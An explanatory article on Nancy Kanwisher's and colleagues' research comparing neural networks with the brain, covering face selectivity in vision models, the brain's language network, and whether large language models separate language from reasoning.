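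A later study from Dobs's own group suggests that the answer depends on which feature of human vision one wants to explain. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) compared five networks of the same design with brain recordings from 22 people who had looked at faces, objects and face-like objects. The three networks trained to categorise objects matched the recordings best, with peak correlations of 0.13 to 0.14, against 0.07 to 0.08 for the other two. Training a network to identify faces as well as categorise objects did not improve the match, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. But only the network trained on both tasks relied, as people do, on face-like features such as "eyes" when it classed an object as a face.

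The size of the network may matter too. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that parts of very simple networks specialized only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and did so more readily when resources were scarce. An "optimized solution" is therefore optimal for a particular environment and level of resources, and Kanwisher's argument depends on both being similar for the brain and the network.

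### Models that do nothing with faces

The results hardest to reconcile with the 2022 explanation come from networks trained without a recognition task. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from pictures without labels. A common method is to crop or alter each picture in two ways, then train the network to treat the two versions as alike and to tell them apart from other pictures. According to the McGovern Institute (2026), Kanwisher's group and others have found that models trained on assorted images without further instruction develop selective responses to faces, places, bodies and words. Her laboratory had already found brain regions that respond most strongly to each of these categories.

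Janini and Cichy compared eight self-supervised networks with fMRI scans of 32 people, using 5,152 images in 40 groups. They identified face and scene units in the networks the same way they located the face and place areas in each person. Across the 40 groups, the scene units' average responses correlated at 0.93 with those of the place area. The correlation between the face units and the face area was 0.73, or 0.59 without the pictures of faces. The human face area responded more to cartoon faces than to objects, but the face units did so in only one of the eight networks, and in four they responded more to objects.

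Cognitive scientists had generally reasoned that the brain developed these regions because of what it does next with the information. Faces matter for social life and places for navigation. Kanwisher pointed out to the McGovern Institute that the models single out the same categories without having these uses for them. She does not think this rules out the older ideas about the brain, but she thinks it proves that there can be "shockingly similar things for very different reasons".

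That reading is sensible, but it weakens the inference from networks to brains. If the same organisation can arise for different reasons, finding it in a network trained for one purpose shows only that this purpose could have produced it in the brain. The self-supervised models also show that a network can develop face-selective units without two competing recognition tasks. Dobs's experiment still shows more than the existence of selective units, because damage to one part of her network mainly harmed face recognition. Janini and Cichy make the related point that the brain can use features for specialized jobs even if a general way of learning created them.

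In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) go further and question whether the face area is specific to faces at all. They trained networks from scratch to predict the activity of individual voxels in people's scans. The model of the face area became selective for heads, though it never received a label. They then retrained it without any pictures containing people. This time, 1,935 of the units representing voxels were selective for heads, compared with 2,192 before, although the selectivity was somewhat weaker. Khosla and Wehbe conclude that the area responds to general visual patterns that are typical of faces but can also occur in other things.

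Their result shows that the area's weaker responses to things other than faces follow a pattern closely related to its preference for faces. It also fits the recordings from Tsao's laboratory, in which face cells used a general code for about the first 100 milliseconds, but fMRI is too slow to separate that phase from the face-specific code that followed. Training the model without pictures of people does not show how the area would develop in someone who had never seen faces, because the people scanned had seen them all their lives.

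Kanwisher's group is now studying how a model's training experience affects which selective regions develop. She and Josh McDermott have also begun to pilot experiments on AI models before testing people, and to generate pictures or sounds for studies with AI. A pilot on a model can show that a set of pictures is badly chosen before anyone is scanned. It cannot replace the scan, because the model may be wrong about the very thing the experiment is meant to test.

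How far to trust such a model depends partly on which part of the visual system it represents. The ventral pathway, which includes the face area, handles object recognition, while the dorsal pathway supports visually guided action and the lateral pathway processes movement and social information. Networks trained only on still pictures seemed to predict all three about equally well, which is odd given their different functions. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) suspected that the methods used to compare networks with brains were the reason. The usual methods either combine a network's units freely to fit the brain or compare only the overall pattern of similarities between pictures, so they can miss differences in what individual units or cells respond to most strongly.

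The three researchers broke down the responses of four people, and of the networks, into 20 basic components each. The ventral pathway's components included ones for faces, places, bodies, food and text, and the lateral pathway's included ones for group interactions and hand actions. For every pair of pictures, the researchers checked how often both pictures produced their strongest response in the same component, and compared the results between brain and network. On this measure, AlexNet's correlation with the ventral pathway was 0.187. Its correlations with the lateral and dorsal pathways were 0.047 and 0.058, close to those of an untrained network. The usual method of predicting brain responses had given scores of 0.180 for the ventral pathway, 0.179 for the lateral and 0.232 for the dorsal. Marvi and his co-authors suggest that networks trained on video might do better for the lateral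 pathway, and models of physical reasoning for the dorsal one.

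## What does she say about language, thought and large language models?

Evelina Fedorenko, Kanwisher's former postdoctoral researcher, used the method that had identified the face area to study language. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes the work as a collaboration between the two. A volunteer in the scanner reads sentences and strings of made-up words, and the researchers mark the brain regions that respond more to the sentences. These regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, together form the language network.

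Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Idan Blank, Kanwisher, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fedorenko review the evidence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). The brain's language network responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code, listen to music or think about what someone else believes. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language to brain damage, yet some can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect.

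Logic is a demanding test because a logical argument combines small parts into larger ones, much as a sentence does. *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026) describes a study by Hope Kean, Fedorenko, Rosemary Varley and others. Two people with severe language loss after strokes had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as reversing the digits. They also completed geometric patterns. They did as well as a control group and could convey the rules with gestures or a sketch. Scans of healthy adults showed that logical reasoning did not draw on the language areas. Although the study had only two patients, even one is enough to show that an adult can reason this way without much working language. But both had learned language before their strokes, so the study can't show whether someone could acquire the ability without it.

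Another result from Fedorenko's group seems at first to conflict with this. Agata Wolna, Fedorenko and others used scans of more than 700 people to identify 17 further regions involved in language, as Trafton (2026) reports in *The brain’s language network is more extensive than previously thought*. Some are in the cerebellum and the hippocampus, far from the classic areas. The new regions take up about 5% of the brain's volume, roughly the size of a large strawberry. Fedorenko had seen activity outside the classic areas early in her career, but faced "a huge amount of resistance" when she tried to include it in her papers.

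This changes the map more than it changes the main claim. Kanwisher's argument depends on some brain tissue responding to language and not to other kinds of thinking, but that tissue doesn't have to be in one place. Researchers still don't know what most of the new regions do.

### Comparing language models with the brain

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings from people's language areas. Others had already made such comparisons for vision. The team included Kanwisher, Tenenbaum and Fedorenko. Two of the three sets of recordings came from fMRI, one of people reading short passages and the other of people listening to five-minute stories. The third came from electrodes on the brain's surface while people read sentences one word at a time.

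The researchers fitted each model to the brain's responses to some of the text and tested it on the rest, much as Ratan Murty and colleagues did with photographs. Brain recordings are noisy, so the team also estimated the best score any model could reach and expressed each result as a share of that score.

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, did best overall. It reached nearly 100% of the ceiling on both sets of reading data and 32% on the stories. Earlier generations of models had typically accounted for at most 30 to 50% of the predictable signal. Across the 43 models, those that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44, and to better predict how long 180 people spent reading each word of a story. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical, had no such link. Schrimpf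 and his co-authors took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised to make predictions that help it extract meaning.

The figure of nearly 100% is relative to a ceiling, which was a correlation of 0.32 for the passages and 0.17 for the electrode data. Even a model with a perfect score would have correlated only that well with the recorded activity. The model therefore captured nearly all of the predictable part of those recordings, not of the brain's activity as a whole.

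A good fit also does not show how the brain came to work that way. An untrained GPT-2 XL, with random connection strengths, still averaged about 51% across the three datasets. Random codes for words, equally large but without the model's structure, stayed below 15%. Much of the match therefore came from the network's design rather than from training it to predict words. The 43 models also differed in many respects, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prediction. Schrimpf and colleagues thought that retraining many models on many tasks might settle the matter, but it was too expensive.

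*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another explanation for the same kind of result. Learning to predict words may lead a model to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and the brain could use similar features without being a prediction machine. The broader debate continued in November 2026, when The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covered an exchange between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether models that predict brain activity also help to explain it. By then Meta, Stanford and others were training large models directly on brain data.

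### Two kinds of competence

People usually take fluent language as a sign of a thinking mind, because until recently only people produced it. Mahowald and colleagues warn of two mistakes that result. One is to assume that a model that writes well must also think well. The other is to dismiss a model as an account of human language because it reasons badly. The human language network can't do arithmetic either, and people don't count that as a failure of the network.

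To avoid both mistakes, Kanwisher and her five co-authors separate formal from functional competence. Formal competence is command of the rules and patterns of a language. It lets a speaker choose "are" in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", although the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, drawing on reasoning, knowledge and an understanding of other people. Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is the word "Water!" Grammar does not help a listener tell whether the speaker is thirsty in a desert or is a hiker warning a friend about a hidden stream.

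The evidence for formal competence was already strong. One model, trained on about as much language as a child might encounter, chose the grammatical sentence in 86% of test pairs, compared with 89% for people. Language models had also learned that English allows "a beautiful five days in Austin" but not "a days". Linguists had long argued that nobody could learn such rules from the statistics of language alone, and Kanwisher and her co-authors think the models have overturned some of those claims.

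A later experiment fits the distinction. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* follows one model through its training. Between about 5 billion and 13 billion words or word fragments of training text, as the model learned to produce well-formed prose, a difference appeared in how well it predicted activity in the two halves of the brain. Its performance on school mathematics and common-sense questions showed no matching change.

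The paper's examples of poor functional competence are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three digits. Some models seemed to understand that a person who had not seen an object move would look for it in the old place, but they scored below chance when experimenters changed the story so that someone told the person where it was. Models could also write incoherent text such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown."

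By August 2026 the gap between models' language and reasoning abilities had narrowed greatly. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six models 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Average scores ranged from 81% on the physical tasks to 85% on the language tasks, a far smaller gap than the one the 2023 paper described. The six models were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these figures understate what current systems can do. The distinction between the two competences may still be useful, but "good at language, bad at thought" no longer describes the leading models.

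### Separate parts, built in or learned

Mahowald and colleagues also suggested that a model that uses language as people do would need, or at least benefit from, separate machinery for formal and functional competence. Engineers could build in the separate parts, for instance by connecting a language model to a calculator or a memory store, or the parts could emerge during training, as they had in Katharina Dobs's network for faces and objects. The researchers thought that building them in was perhaps the safest approach, but accepted that a system without them could in principle behave the same way.

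*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looked for the division inside existing models and found some separation, according to Han and colleagues. Han's group, which included Fedorenko but not Kanwisher, ran a finer test. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each unit in a model, they estimated how much the answer would shift if they replaced the unit's activity on one problem with its activity on the other. They kept the most important 0.1% of units for each task and checked how much the sets overlapped.

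Tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these units on average, and tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. When the researchers disrupted the units for one task, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on other kinds. When they disrupted the language units, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly went on reasoning correctly. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

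Nobody had built these divisions into the models, so learning alone can produce them. The result also bears on Kanwisher's question of why brains specialise at all. One proposed reason is that a brain saves energy by using only a few cells for each job. A language model isn't penalised for using more of its units, so saving energy can't be the only thing that leads to specialisation.

The models match the brain less exactly than the paper's summary suggests. Han's team assigns physical and formal reasoning to two distinct brain networks. But Mahowald and colleagues had listed physical reasoning among the functions of the general network for difficult tasks, and Jason Fischer, Kanwisher and others found that the two networks overlap. Physical and formal reasoning seem to be more clearly separated in the models than neuroscientists can yet show them to be in the brain. The effects were also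 uneven, and disrupting the units for social reasoning lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 7.9%.

### What it takes to understand a sentence

In *What does it mean to understand language?*, first posted in November 2025, Casto, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Kanwisher (2026) discuss what the language network contributes to understanding if it doesn't reason. They think it reaches only a "shallow" understanding. It recognises the words, works out how they fit together and forms a rough representation of the meaning, based entirely on how people use words.

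They illustrate this with the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have," which sounds fine but makes no sense. Another example describes a man transferring wet glue from one piece of wood to another. A reader can follow that sentence without deciding whether he scraped the glue off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together. Working that out takes a mental model of the scene, and they call this deep understanding. They hypothesize that it requires "exportation", in which the language network passes information to other brain systems that deal with minds, objects, places, sights or movements.

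Some of the evidence for shallowness is good. The language network responds as strongly to the famous nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, as it does to a plausible sentence about Sally walking her dog, so it doesn't seem to check sentences against the world. Severe damage to the language areas can also leave a person's knowledge of the world intact. On the other hand, the network's representations are similar for paraphrases and even translations, so they are not tied to exact wording.

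The evidence for exportation is clear only for thinking about other people's thoughts. The region that Rebecca Saxe and Kanwisher identified for this responds when people read about someone's beliefs, even if they have no question to answer afterwards. The evidence for physical reasoning and places is preliminary. Kanwisher and her co-authors quote Steinbeck's description of a man's face in *The Grapes of Wrath* and ask whether it would activate a reader's fusiform face area. The area responds when an experimenter tells people to imagine a face, but nobody knows whether reading alone is enough.

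Casto and colleagues acknowledge that some studies have found no exportation where it might be expected under their hypothesis, including one in which people understood descriptions of motion without using the brain's visual motion regions. They also note that activity in another region would not prove deep understanding, because a reader can try to picture a scene and fail, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure how deeply someone has understood a sentence. The lack of a measure seems the most serious problem, because a defender of the hypothesis could explain away any failure to find exportation by saying that the reader had understood only shallowly.

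The paper is also less prescriptive about AI design than its 2023 predecessor. Kanwisher and her co-authors treat early models such as GPT-2 as the clearest examples of a system with only shallow understanding. They think that a language model with added parts for vision, physics or logic most directly parallels the brain. But they cite Han's work to show that models trained only on text can develop brain-like specialization on their own, and they leave open whether a machine needs extra modules for deep understanding. Such models might help show how exportation works, since researchers can inspect and alter every connection. In her known remarks on AI, Kanwisher treats it as a scientific model and takes no position on its risks or on policy.

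### Can language build thought?

Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and two colleagues think this line of work underrates language. In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026), they argue that learning a language helps to create general intelligence in people and in machines. A vocabulary gives each learner thousands of abstractions that earlier generations worked out. Few people could invent exact number words, but almost anyone can learn them, and people without them struggle to represent exact quantities. To predict text of every kind, a network must learn much of the structure of the world that the text describes.

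They support this with studies of what happens when language is missing or disrupted. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with some tasks about other minds and about space. Adults find new categories easier to learn when the categories have names. Some people with aphasia do worse on supposedly non-verbal reasoning, which conflicts with the simplest reading of Kean's result. But strokes are rarely confined to the language network, so a patient who reasons badly may have damage elsewhere and is less informative than one who reasons well.

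Lupyan and his co-authors accept that the brain separates language from other thinking. In their view, parts of language processing become specialised through practice, and little can be learned from this about how the other abilities arose. They object to applying the distinction to language models. A model may use different mechanisms for grammar and for diagnosing a patient, but it learned to diagnose from language, and it often does better at such tasks when it first writes out its reasoning. In the reading list of their 2025 preprint, they call the dissociation paper "provocative" and say that the models' performance does not support its distinction.

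The two sides are closer than this suggests. Mahowald and colleagues had already written that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence, and that children with delayed access to language are slower to develop social reasoning. Kanwisher's evidence is mostly about which parts of an adult's brain are active during a task, whereas Lupyan's is about how a mind becomes able to do the task. A person could need language to learn about numbers and still do sums without it as an adult.

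They do differ over what the success of language models means. Lupyan takes it as a sign that language itself carries much of what makes human thought general. The 2023 paper treats next-word prediction as enough for grammar but probably not for everything else, and the progress of models since then supports Lupyan on that point. That progress is not a clean test, because developers also train models on specific tasks and with human feedback. As a better test, Lupyan and colleagues suggest comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other kinds of data. They predict that the second group would struggle with analogies, understanding other minds and learning a wide range of new skills.
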